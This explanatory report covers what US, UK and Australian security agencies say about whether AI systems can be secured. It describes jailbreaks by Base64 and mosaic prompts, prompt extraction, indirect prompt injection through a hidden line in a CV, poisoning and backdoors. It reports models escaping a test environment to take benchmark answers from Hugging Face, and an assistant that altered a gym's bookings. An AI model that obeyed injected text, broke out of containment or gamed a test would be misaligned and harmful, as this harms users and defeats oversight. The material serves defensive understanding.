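# What government security agencies say about whether AI systems can be secured

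## The agencies, their documents and the question they answer

Government bodies that advise on computer security say that defences for artificial intelligence (AI) systems are incomplete, and that some of the gaps may never close. The main statements come from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails, the constraints that developers place on an AI system's behaviour, holds against every hostile prompt. David C, a technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that developers may never fully fix prompt injection. In this attack, a piece of text makes a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind ChatGPT) follow an attacker's instructions.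 In July the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) told organisations not to assume that AI agents, which plan and take actions through software tools with little human intervention, will always behave as intended.

Security advice normally describes a flaw and how to fix it, but here officials describe a flaw, say they know of no complete fix, and advise organisations on how to use the technology anyway. In the same July statement, ASD encourages them to keep adopting AI. Whether this position is coherent depends on exactly what each agency claims and what it means by security.

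### AI as the weapon and AI as the target

News reports tend to confuse the question of whether attackers can use AI to break into other people's computers with the question of whether anyone can make an AI system itself secure. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of 'unprecedented' AI threat* (2026) is about the first question. It reports a warning that hackers and state-backed groups use AI to find weaknesses faster and to attack at greater scale. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) also addresses the first question, describing attackers who use AI to turn a newly found flaw into a working attack within hours and to hit many victims at once. A bank could patch every server on the day a flaw came to light and still run a customer chatbot that a stranger can manipulate through conversation. The official admissions of incomplete defence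 concern this second problem, the security of the AI system itself.

The two share vocabulary. A harness, for example, is the software around a model that gives it tools, checks its output and limits what it can do. In an update on harnesses, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wrote mostly about ones that look for flaws in ordinary software, such as a Microsoft harness that coordinates more than 100 specialised agents. In *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses*, the agency announced separate guidance on how a harness affects an agent's security.

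A single event can also raise both questions. ASD's July statement followed a test in which OpenAI ran its models on a benchmark of hacking skill. The models got out of their test environment, partly through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, and entered the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform for AI researchers, to get the answers. The event was both an attack on Hugging Face by AI and a failure by OpenAI to contain an AI system, although OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity.

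### The attacks, and what counts as a defence

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of AI systems, and of defences against them. A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from patterns in data rather than from rules a programmer wrote, and an attacker can take advantage of those patterns. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of altered images that have led vision systems to classify stop signs as speed limit signs. The field also covers tampering with training data and extracting private information from a trained model, and it applies to many AI systems besides chatbots.

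Prompt injection is a problem specific to language models. When a developer builds an assistant for a bank, the developer's instructions, the customer's question and any records the model needs all go into one body of text, the prompt. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the hostile text. *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, by David C, describes a company chatbot that a hostile user coaxed into making upsetting or embarrassing statements, which soon appeared on social media. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants the text in something the model will read and needs no access to the system. In David C's example, a fraudster sends a bank customer a transaction request with instructions hidden in its reference field. When the customer later asks the assistant whether this month's spending is up, the assistant reads the transactions, follows the hidden instructions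 and sends the customer's money to the fraudster, even though the customer has done nothing careless.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained or told it to refuse. For example, a model that refuses a plain request for malware may comply when an attacker rewords the request to hide its purpose. A jailbreaker wants to get past the model's refusals, while an attacker who uses prompt injection usually wants the data and powers of the application around the model. Officials have not always distinguished the two terms. In 2023, Martin R's *Thinking about the security of AI systems* defined prompt injection as user input designed to make a model behave in an unintended way, which would cover most jailbreaks. David C's 2025 definition is narrower and depends on developers combining their own instructions with untrusted content in one prompt. The distinction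 matters when comparing the American and British claims, because NIST explains its proof mainly through jailbreaks and David C's argument is about injection.

A mitigation is any measure that lowers the chance of an attack or the harm it does. A full mitigation removes the weakness itself. Residual risk is the risk that remains once all the mitigations are in place. The bank could screen transaction references for suspicious wording, which makes a successful attack less likely, or require customers to confirm each payment by hand, which limits the damage. Neither measure makes the assistant better at telling a payment reference from an instruction. The residual risk is that a distracted customer may still press "confirm", or that the assistant may give a false account of the month's spending. When David C doubts that anyone will ever totally mitigate prompt injection, the doubt is about a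 full mitigation, and partial ones may still work well.

### Who wrote what, and with what authority

The British warnings began on 30 August 2023, when the NCSC, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, published two blog posts for security professionals. Martin R, a data science researcher there, wrote that there was no failsafe way to remove the risk of prompt injection. David C wrote that there were "no surefire mitigations" yet and that the weakness might be inherent in the technology. The posts carry the names of individual officials and are less formal than agency guidance.

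NIST is a standards body within the US Department of Commerce, and organisations follow its guidance voluntarily. The first edition of its main report on AI security, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2024), is numbered 100-2e2023, although NIST's record of it dates from 4 January 2024. The second edition, published in March 2025, had six authors from NIST, Northeastern University, the technology company Cisco, and the American and British governments' institutes for AI safety and security. NIST's editorial board approved the text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* is a survey that draws on the research literature, conversations with experts and its authors' own work.

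Vassilev and colleagues also state the report's limits. It has no legal force. They decline to recommend how much risk is tolerable because, they say, this depends heavily on the application. A hospital can therefore learn from the report which defences have known weaknesses, but not whether its own system is safe enough to run. The report also leaves out failures that involve no attacker, such as plain inaccuracy. Anyone who wants to argue from it to misalignment, where an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend, has to account for that exclusion, since misalignment needs no attacker.

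The best-known British statement is again a signed blog post, dated 8 December 2025, in which David C makes the central claim in the first person ("I'd argue"). David C is the NCSC's Technical Director for Platforms Research, and the agency published the post. It therefore carries more weight than a private opinion, though it is still one senior specialist's argument. Its practical steps have more authority because David C aligns them with a published standard on baseline AI security from the standards body ETSI.

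The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) has more institutional backing. Six agencies wrote it together and released it on 1 May, so it can't be attributed to one official's views. ASD's Australian Cyber Security Centre is listed first. The others are the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre and the British NCSC. NIST is not among them. The five countries make up the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance. A note by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Multi-Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), describes the document as the alliance's first cyber security guidance specifically on agents. It is still only advice, which the agencies "strongly recommend" to government, operators of critical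 infrastructure and industry.

Two weeks later, on 14 May, the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), which contains the proof that NIST announced in June. Its sole author is a NIST scientist who is also the lead author of both editions of the report. The proof's validity doesn't depend on who employs its author, and readers can check it themselves. NIST's news release of 9 June matters because in it the agency endorses a practical reading of the result, that developers should give up "one and done" security and keep searching for new attacks.

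ASD, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, has commented most often since then, usually in short texts and often in response to an incident. Its statement on the OpenAI test came out on 24 July. On 11 August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a news report about an AI assistant that had changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes too far ahead and had removed another customer from a waiting list. No attacker was involved. Besides the guidance on harnesses, the agency has also published an alert, *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* gives the bluntest version of the agency's view, but the outlet worded that headline, so it is poor evidence of how firmly ASD put the point. On 12 November the agency added *Securing AI testing environments*, which cautions against relying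 solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

### Three meanings of "secured"

Much of the apparent conflict between "AI cannot be secured" and "adopt AI carefully" arises because "secured" can mean at least three things.

A system is attack-proof if no attack on it can succeed. Testers who find no working attack have not shown that a system is attack-proof, because someone else may later find a prompt that works. NIST says that conventional security methods can never make AI attack-proof. David C has a similar doubt about protecting language models from prompt injection, but states it less absolutely.

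A system is costly to attack if breaking it takes more than the attacker can afford or stands to gain. Most locks are secure only in this sense. Vassilev sets the same aim in NIST's release, which is to push the cost of finding a new exploit above the attacker's resources. This kind of security depends on who is attacking, since a price that deters a petty fraudster will not deter an intelligence service. It can also be lost as attacks get cheaper. ASD observes in its update on harnesses that AI tools for finding software flaws lower the cost and the skill that opportunistic attackers need. If similar tools make hostile prompts cheap to find, a system that was too expensive to break one year may be affordable to break the next, and the use of AI as a weapon would then affect the security of AI as a target.

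A system is contained if a successful attack does little harm. Containment depends less on the model than on what the model can reach. If the bank's assistant can read transactions but can't send money, the fraudster's hidden instructions may still hijack the model, but they can't make it empty the account. David C was already recommending containment in 2023, advising readers to design a system so that its owner could accept the worst thing the application is permitted to do. Vassilev also includes it, describing it as limiting the impact of an attack and recovering quickly.

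A system can have one of these properties without the others. An assistant may be easy to hijack but well contained, or so secure that only a state could break it and yet have access to everything its owner has. Containment suits prompt injection, because the damage usually comes from an action and the designer can withhold the tool needed to take it. It does much less against a jailbreak that yields instructions for making a biological weapon, because the answer itself is the harm. The developer then has to make the jailbreak difficult or block the answer before it reaches the user.

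## Why NIST says no defence against attacks on AI is foolproof

When NIST released the first edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* on 4 January 2024, the agency wrote in a press announcement that attackers can make AI systems malfunction and that "there's no foolproof defense that their developers can employ". That line is the agency's unsigned summary, not a quotation from the lead author, Apostol Vassilev. The announcement quotes him separately as saying that the available defences lack robust assurances that they fully mitigate the risks, and that anyone who claims to have solved the theoretical problems of securing AI is "selling snake oil".

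NIST also qualified the line with the words "as yet" and gave part of the reason, which is that training datasets are far too large for people to monitor and filter. That reason applies to some attacks more than others, since even perfectly clean training data would not stop someone from painting a misleading line on a road. The report itself gives fuller reasons. In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues write that theoretical results imply that fully robust systems "may be mathematically impossible without additional assumptions". This is a stronger claim than "as yet", because better engineering can't overcome a mathematical impossibility, but "may" and "additional assumptions" leave the question open.

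### How NIST sorts attacks

Both editions classify an attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The type is either predictive AI, which labels or forecasts things, or generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. An attacker may be able to control some of the training data, or only to send the system queries. The attacker's knowledge ranges from everything about the system, in a "white-box" attack, to almost nothing, in a "black-box" attack.

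In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a predictive AI system already in use, without controlling its training. In NIST's example, someone paints confusing lane markings that make a driverless car veer off the road. A poisoning attack happens during training. An attacker might slip abusive language into the conversation records used to train a chatbot, so that the chatbot later uses such language with customers. Alina Oprea, a co-author of the report, said that controlling a few dozen training samples can be enough.

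In a privacy attack, the attacker tries to extract information. Vassilev and colleagues cite researchers who used a small, fixed set of queries, such as a request to repeat every sentence in the conversation. For some combinations of model and dataset, the queries recovered more than 60% of developers' hidden prompts. Misuse attacks include jailbreaks, such as writing a forbidden request in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text. The model may be able to read Base64 even though its safety training contained nothing like it.

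These attacks all exploit learned behaviour but have little else in common, and a defence against one often does nothing against another. For example, removing every abusive sentence from the training data does nothing to stop attacks that use lane markings or Base64.

### What the 2025 edition changed

The 2024 edition by Vassilev and colleagues already had a section on indirect prompt injection, which included a category of "abuse violations". NIST described an abuse attack as one in which someone plants false information in a web page or document that an AI system then absorbs. The 2025 edition has a misuse category instead.

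The 2025 edition attributes indirect injection to generative models taking in data and instructions through the same channel. Its examples include injected text that stops a service from working, corrupts its answers or leaks private data. One malicious email could instruct an email assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list, and so spread like a computer worm. Because current mitigations do not give full protection, Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers assume injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted material. A designer might, for example, divide the work between several models with different permissions.

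In a short new section on agents, Vassilev and colleagues describe research on agent security as still in its early stages. Because agents act through tools, an attacker who hijacks one can run code or steal data.

The two new authors were Maia Hamin, from the American AI institute, and Xander Davies, from the British one. A British government specialist was therefore a named author of NIST's account of incomplete defences almost nine months before David C's post for the NCSC. NIST said in its March 2025 announcement that it planned to update the report every year.

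### Trade-offs, theory and testing

Vassilev and colleagues discuss three general difficulties in defending AI systems. One is a trade-off between accuracy on ordinary inputs and robustness, meaning performance under attack. Systems optimised only for accuracy tend to be less robust, and systems optimised for robustness may be less accurate and less fair. For example, spammers can change almost any wording, so a spam filter that ignored everything they could change would also lose the clues that catch most ordinary spam.

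Some systems are badly made, and their developers can improve robustness without reducing accuracy. Once a developer has made all such improvements, the system is on what economists call the Pareto front, where improving either property worsens the other. Vassilev and colleagues say that in most cases no point on the front is mathematically best, so an organisation has to decide which property matters more for its use.

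No one has a security proof for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use. Cryptographers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions, but AI developers mostly adopt defences because they seem to work. According to Vassilev and colleagues, Florian Tramèr has shown that detecting adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, is equivalent to classifying them robustly, though in his paper's title Tramèr calls detection only "nearly" as hard. Adding an alarm that detects attacks on a weak model is therefore about as difficult as building a robust model. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a result by Zhen Fang and colleagues that spotting inputs unlike the training data is impossible in general when the unfamiliar inputs overlap with the familiar ones.

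A related risk for buyers of models is a backdoor, a hidden function that an attacker can trigger later. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues described a way to plant backdoors that Vassilev and colleagues call undetectable, adding the condition "if proven practical". If the method works in practice, a company could not rely on inspecting a model it had bought and would have to trust everyone who had worked on it.

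Formal verification could in principle provide the missing guarantees. Engineers use it in avionics and cryptography to prove mathematically that a system meets its specification. But it is so expensive that they use it mainly where regulators require it. To apply it to modern AI, researchers would have to extend it to the algebra inside neural networks, scale it up to very large models and keep up with frequent changes to the code.

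The remaining difficulty is evaluating defences. Researchers test them under different assumptions and with different methods, so their results often can't be compared. A defence also has to withstand attacks that nobody has thought of yet, so the people who propose it should try hard to break it themselves. This takes time, and Vassilev and colleagues observe that new defences often look very powerful and then quickly fail against unforeseen attacks. More money and effort could reduce the difficulty of evaluation more directly than the other two.

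### The limits of filtering outputs

In a later passage on risk management, the 2025 edition cites two theoretical results about language models. One concerns filters that check a model's answer before the user sees it. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) distinguish filters that search for particular words from filters that block text by its meaning, such as instructions for crime. They argue that a filter that blocks by meaning cannot be both reliable and useful if it checks only the output.

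The proof relies on codes. Suppose a filter allows some texts and blocks others. An attacker pairs some blocked texts with allowed ones and tells the model to output the allowed text whenever it would have written its blocked partner. A user who knows the code can translate the output back. The filter checks only the allowed text and cannot detect whether the user has the code. If a text that encodes a blocked one must also be blocked, the filter has to block the allowed text too. Any allowed text could be used this way, so the filter must either block everything or allow everything.

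This standard is very demanding, because the filter has to block any text that might be a disguise, however unlikely. The theorem does not rule out a filter that catches 99% of harmful answers. An arbitrary code is also of little use to an attacker, since anyone with a table pairing a shopping list with a bomb recipe already has the recipe. An attacker needs a general rule, such as a cipher, that works on text the attacker has never seen. Glukhov and colleagues accept this point. They also accept that models may make mistakes when applying such rules, but expect models that can use tools to run code to make fewer.

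Glukhov and colleagues also connect filtering to Rice's theorem, a classic result in computer science. The theorem shows that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. No filter can therefore correctly classify every program a model reads or writes as malicious or safe. The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, which real computers lack, but they point to the long struggle to detect computer viruses as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too.

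Their most practical attack, which they call a mosaic prompt, needs no code. It divides a forbidden request into harmless parts. In separate conversations, a user might ask for an email inviting someone to download an attachment, a function that records keystrokes in a file, and a function that emails a file to a server. Together these make a tool for stealing passwords. Even if a filter allowed only two outputs, the user could let one stand for 0 and the other for 1, then ask for the forbidden text one binary digit at a time. The user must know how the parts fit together, so the attack helps a competent programmer more than a novice.

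Vassilev and colleagues summarise the work as showing that model-based detection cannot prevent all impermissible outputs. That is fair as a warning, but the strict proof covers only filters that check the output alone. Glukhov and colleagues say the proof does not apply to filters that also check the user's request, although these still face mosaic prompts and the problem of judging programs. They did not consider filters that examine a model's internal workings. They conclude that developers should treat harmful output as a security problem and use measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

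### Why reducing a behaviour may not remove it

The other result concerns the model itself. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a probability distribution over text and write it as a mixture of two components:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before anyone enters a prompt. It may help to imagine two authors, one nasty and one polite, with the model guessing which of them is writing. Safety training makes α small. A prompt then works as evidence about the author, and the odds of the ill-behaved component become

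α/(1 − α) × P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt).

A prompt that the nasty author would be likely to write and the polite one would not therefore raises the odds of nasty output.

The theorem requires the two components to remain distinguishable. In text drawn from P₋, each further sentence must on average raise the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio of P₋ to P₊ by more than a fixed amount β, no matter how much text came before. Each sentence then multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by at least e^β on average. The theorem also requires the ill-behaved component to stay ill-behaved after any prompt, so that its average score, on a scale from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), never rises above some negative number γ.

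Suppose that α is one in a million and β is 1. The ill-behaved component's odds start at about 1 to a million, and each sentence multiplies them by e. After 10 sentences the component has about 2% of the weight. Its odds pass even at the 14th sentence, because e^13.8 is about a million, and after 20 sentences it has 99.8% of the weight. If better training cut α to one in a billion, the attacker would need only seven more sentences to reach even odds.

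Even odds are not yet full control. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt of length

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

brings the model's average score below γ + ε. With the same numbers and ε at 0.1, that is about 18 sentences. They also show that common safeguards lengthen the prompt without making the attack impossible. If the developer samples n answers and keeps the best-behaved one, the formula gains a term ln n, so choosing from 100 answers costs the attacker about five more sentences when β is 1. A protective instruction at the start of the prompt adds a length roughly proportional to its own.

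Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Meta's Llama 2 13B chat model. Nobody can extract the ill-behaved component from a real model, so they trained a copy to express the negative side of agreeableness and used it as a stand-in. The difference between the copy and the original gave a β of about 20, far above the 1 in the example. When they gave the original model text written by the copy, it began to behave badly after roughly three sentences. They also found signs that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to distinguish, which would partly cancel its benefit, though they leave this as a conjecture.

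The mixture assumption doesn't hold for every model that can misbehave. Suppose a model always has at least an even chance of correcting itself at the next sentence, however long it has been misbehaving. The chance that it misbehaves for n sentences in a row is then at most 1 in 2ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. A component that always misbehaved and had a fixed weight α would keep that chance at α or above, so this model can't contain one, even though it may misbehave at any point. Vassilev and colleagues leave out the mixture assumption when they report that a model with any probability of an unwanted behaviour has prompts that trigger it. Only experiments can show whether real models correct themselves this dependably, and the Llama experiment suggests that at least one did not.

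Other assumptions may fail too. The two components may become harder to tell apart as a conversation goes on, which would shrink β and mean the attacker needs a longer prompt. The theorem covers only the next sentence, but a harmful plan may be several pages long. The attacker must also be able to write in the style of the ill-behaved component, and a separate filter might detect the result. Wolf and colleagues say that limits on prompt length could in theory protect a model, and they did not analyse methods that adjust a model's internal workings while it runs. Their experiments tested expressed attitudes such as agreeableness, so the results are weaker evidence about dangerous technical help.

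Later theory supports one part of the argument, that standard training reduces unwanted behaviour without removing it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) studies training that rewards good answers and penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. The ideal result multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward and λ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. As long as rewards are finite, this factor is never zero, so an answer that was possible before training remains possible afterwards. For example, if r/λ is 10 lower for a bad answer than for a good one, training makes the bad answer about 22,000 times less likely relative to the good one.

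A developer could lower λ to suppress bad answers further. But Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that when the reward is an imperfect measure of what people want, a lower λ also makes the model exploit the reward's errors more. These results make it unlikely that this kind of training alone would bring α to exactly zero, but they don't show that real models contain a persistent ill-behaved component, which Wolf's theorem also requires.

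### What testing can still do

Both results are about whether a successful attack exists, and an attack can exist but be hard to find. This is why Vassilev and colleagues say that testing before release is still useful despite the theoretical limits. Testers can block many routes of attack, so that a successful attack takes more effort or skill than many would-be attackers can manage. If testers fail to find an attack, that is weaker evidence that the system is safe from attackers with more time, resources or luck than the testers had.

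Vassilev and colleagues therefore say that organisations may need to do more than test a model if it has potentially harmful capabilities or if people trust it with high-stakes decisions. They also suggest containment, on the assumption that a model will produce malicious output if malicious people can reach it.

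## Why the NCSC says prompt injection may never be fully fixed

NIST's theoretical limits apply to attacks on AI in general. The argument David C published in December 2025 is narrower and doesn't rely on mathematics. It starts with SQL injection, an older attack on databases that developers know how to prevent completely. Many security professionals assume prompt injection is much the same problem. David C calls the comparison dangerous because it leads them to expect the same kind of fix.

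### How developers solved SQL injection

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. Suppose a library's website lets visitors search by author, and the program builds each command by pasting the visitor's text between quotation marks:

`SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = 'Austen'`

When a visitor types O'Brien into the search box, the search fails. The database treats the apostrophe as the end of the name and "Brien" as part of the command. That makes the command invalid, so the database returns an error. An attacker could instead type an apostrophe followed by a working command, which the database might run. This can let the attacker copy or change the entire database.

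The solution is a parameterised query, in which the developer writes the command with a gap:

`SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = ?`

The database works out the structure of the command without the visitor's text, then compares that text with the names in the author column. A search for O'Brien now returns books by O'Brien, while a search containing an attacker's command returns nothing because no author has that name. The developer doesn't have to recognise hostile text, because nothing in the gap can become part of the command.

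Developers were slow to use this protection. SQL injection dates from the 1990s, but David C says attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL and few had dealt with the risk. David C warns that a similar wave of breaches may follow if companies build language models into most of their applications without planning for prompt injection.

### The missing boundary

Parameterised queries work because a database already distinguishes commands, which it carries out, from data, which it stores or searches. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the sequence of tokens it is given.

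David C gives the example of a recruitment system that tells a model to score whether a CV meets the employer's requirements, then adds an applicant's CV. The applicant has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. To the recruiter, the scoring request is an instruction and the CV is data, but the model receives both as one run of tokens, so the hidden line can affect its prediction just as the scoring request does.

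A prompt has no equivalent of the question mark in the database query. A developer can put labels around the CV, but the model processes the labels as more text. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering practice that does not create a hard security boundary.

David C lists three approaches that researchers are trying: detecting injection attempts, training models to prioritise instructions over anything in the data that looks like an instruction, and marking the data so that the model can tell it apart. All three try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't have one. They may still help, and later in the post David C recommends marking data to make attacks harder. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reported that David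 C had argued these defences were "doomed to failure", but that phrase does not appear in the post.

### An "inherently confusable deputy"

David C suggests thinking of prompt injection as a confused deputy problem instead, in which someone tricks a program with higher privileges than their own into using those privileges for them. For example, an office print service might be able to read every file. An employee who isn't allowed to open the salary file could ask the service to print it, and the service would do so with its own access. The developer can fix this by making the service check the employee's permissions before it prints, which works because the service can identify who sent the request.

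A language model's output depends on the whole prompt, and no one can reliably tell whose words caused it. If the recruitment model approves a CV, it may be responding to the recruiter's criteria or to the applicant's hidden line. The model therefore can't make the check that fixed the print service, which is why David C calls the model "inherently confusable". Designers should assume that an injection could do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the model's tools.

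### How firm the claim is

David C writes that it is "very possible" that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be, and later that there is "a good chance" of this. In the passage on deputies, David C says more strongly that the risk "can't be mitigated". This most likely means that it can't be fully mitigated, since much of the post is a list of mitigations. David C is confident about "current" language models and less certain about future ones.

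The NCSC's position has hardened since 2023, when Martin R and David C both wrote that nobody had a sure defence yet. According to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), the NCSC also suggested then that prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future". By 2025 David C thought even this comparison might be too hopeful, because SQL injection turned out to be fixable.

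In its headline about the Australian Signals Directorate's (ASD) guidance on harnesses, iTnews wrote that prompt injection "cannot be fixed". That is a firmer claim than anything David C wrote about the future. ASD describes the guidance more neutrally, as an explanation of how a harness influences security, governance and operational risk. iTnews summarised the advice as "Urges harness controls", and those controls make sense whether a fix is impossible or merely unavailable.

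### How well defences inside the model have worked

A model with no built-in boundary between instructions and data might still learn to tell them apart. People have no separate channel for instructions either, yet few recruiters would obey an instruction hidden in a CV. If training could make models as hard to fool as a sensible employee, the missing boundary would matter much less.

Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, which David C's post links to, tested 12 recently published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections and found every one vulnerable. The defences ranged from simple prompting to adversarial training, in which developers train a model on examples of attacks. Nasr and colleagues wanted to show that the usual evaluations are misleading. They warn against using their results to rank the defences, because they tested the defences on different benchmarks.

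Much of the problem is that developers often test a defence against a fixed list of attacks, while a real attacker can see what fails and try something else. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measures the difference on two small models. On one, Qwen3-4B, the highest attack success rate, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks let through as many as half of the adaptive attacks.

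*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar test with an automated attacker, which revised its attempts over hundreds of rounds. It made more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Three larger models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, leaked all the secrets placed in their prompts, though Claude took longer. The only defence that held used ordinary application code to check each answer before the user saw it, and nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks.

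That check was a simpler task than most filters face, assuming the developer knew exactly which secrets to look for. Glukhov and colleagues' argument about codes suggests that a model could disguise a secret so that a simple text search would miss it. Still, the experiment supports David C's preference for controls outside the model. None of these studies rules out a better training method in future, but they give buyers good reason to doubt a defence that its developer has tested only against known attacks.

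### Whether a different kind of model could have the boundary

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn the argument about missing boundaries into a theorem. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The word "approve" gets the same embedding whether the recruiter or the applicant wrote it. Suppose that a detector has to judge from the model's internal numbers whether a piece of text came from a trusted or an untrusted source, and that each is equally likely. The lowest error rate that any detector can achieve is

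½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the two sources' numbers are. It is 0 if both sources produce the same numbers equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same numbers. With a TV of 0.98, even the best detector is wrong 1% of the time. The error falls to zero only if the two sets of numbers never overlap. From this and two further steps, Pant and colleagues conclude that nothing inside such a model can guarantee perfect prevention of prompt injection.

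The conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Single words clearly overlap, but the numbers deeper inside a model also reflect each word's position and context, and Pant and colleagues assume that these numbers overlap without proving it. Their definition of security also fits prompt injection poorly. It requires two inputs with the same meaning, such as a request in plain English and the same request in Base64, to always lead to exactly the same probabilities of security-relevant actions. A model would fail this test if its chance of refusing moved from 99.0% to 99.1% between the two, but would pass if it obeyed every injected instruction in every encoding. The theorem therefore gives little idea of how often real attacks would succeed.

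The NCSC's argument also doesn't cover every design. A model could process trusted and untrusted text in separate components, or have fixed limits on which parts of the text can influence its decisions. A program outside the model could also decide which actions to allow. Researchers are already trying to change models themselves. For example, *Heads of Security* (2026) reports that a model is more robust to prompt injection when it has learned gates on attention, the mechanism that combines information from different parts of a text. But a gate learned from examples can make mistakes on new ones, so it doesn't guarantee protection.

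The history of buffer overflows gives some reason to think prompt injection could eventually be fixed. In a buffer overflow, an attacker's data spills into a part of memory where the computer runs it as code. David C groups this attack with SQL injection as a case where instructions and data are inherently different. But as Pant and colleagues point out, conventional computers keep both in the same memory, and engineers took about three decades to contain the problem, partly by building hardware that blocks code from running in memory reserved for data. Engineers might one day develop an equivalent for language models.

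A barrier between data and instructions would be harder to build in a language model, though. A processor fetches data and runs instructions as separate operations, so engineers can put a barrier between them, but a language model has only one operation. People also want documents to influence what a model does. If someone asks an assistant to do everything on a colleague's to-do list, it has to take instructions from the list, which a strict barrier would prevent.

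### Putting the boundary outside the model

Developers can instead accept that the model can be confused and limit the actions it can trigger. David C calls a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich one of the first major publications on this approach. Their system, CaMeL, keeps untrusted content away from the component that plans which tools to use. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) works out what similar designs can guarantee.

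In Dongol's version, a trusted planner turns the user's request into a fixed list of steps before the agent reads anything that a stranger may have written. The language model does the steps that need language, such as summarising an email. Trusted software called a monitor allows or denies each tool call. The monitor can also put up a "fence", which withdraws certain tools for the rest of the task.

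Suppose Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent has her account number in its memory and can open web pages. An attacker wrote the email and included an instruction to open a web address containing the account number, which would reveal the number to whoever runs the site. With a fence, the monitor withdraws web access as soon as the agent reads the email. The model may still try to open the address, but the monitor blocks the call.

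Dongol proves that an injection can't leak anything more than an agent with the same plan and monitor would leak if it never obeyed untrusted text, provided the monitor withdraws every tool an injection could use by the time the first untrusted text arrives. A proof-checking program has verified this. For example, if Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an injection that obtains the calendar causes no additional leak, but one that also obtains a private reset code does. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call, that the secrets don't affect when the model obeys it, and that the attacker sees the agent's messages but not exactly when each step happens.

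The protection depends on when the restrictions take effect and what exactly the user approves. If the agent reads the email before its tool calls are restricted, an injected call can go out first. If Alice approves any single use of the "send" tool, an injection can use that approval to send private data instead of her reply. Having her approve the exact message prevents this, because only that message can be sent. Similarly, a bank's "confirm" button should approve a specific payee and amount, not just a payment.

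The guarantee covers leaks but not harmful actions that reveal nothing, such as deleting files. It also excludes agents whose model chooses each step as it goes, because they have no fixed plan. A fence can make an agent less useful. For example, an agent that loses its "send" tool when it opens an email can't reply to that email. Dongol points out that a monitor that denied every call would count as secure.

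A fixed plan would only partly protect David C's recruiter. If the plan is to read a CV, get a score from the model and record it, the hidden line can't make the agent email other applicants' details to a stranger, but it can still raise the score because the model produces it. A limit outside the model can fully prevent some of the consequences of prompt injection, even though the model's weakness remains. This fits David C's argument, so "may never be fixed" is a poor guide to how much harm a well-designed system would allow.

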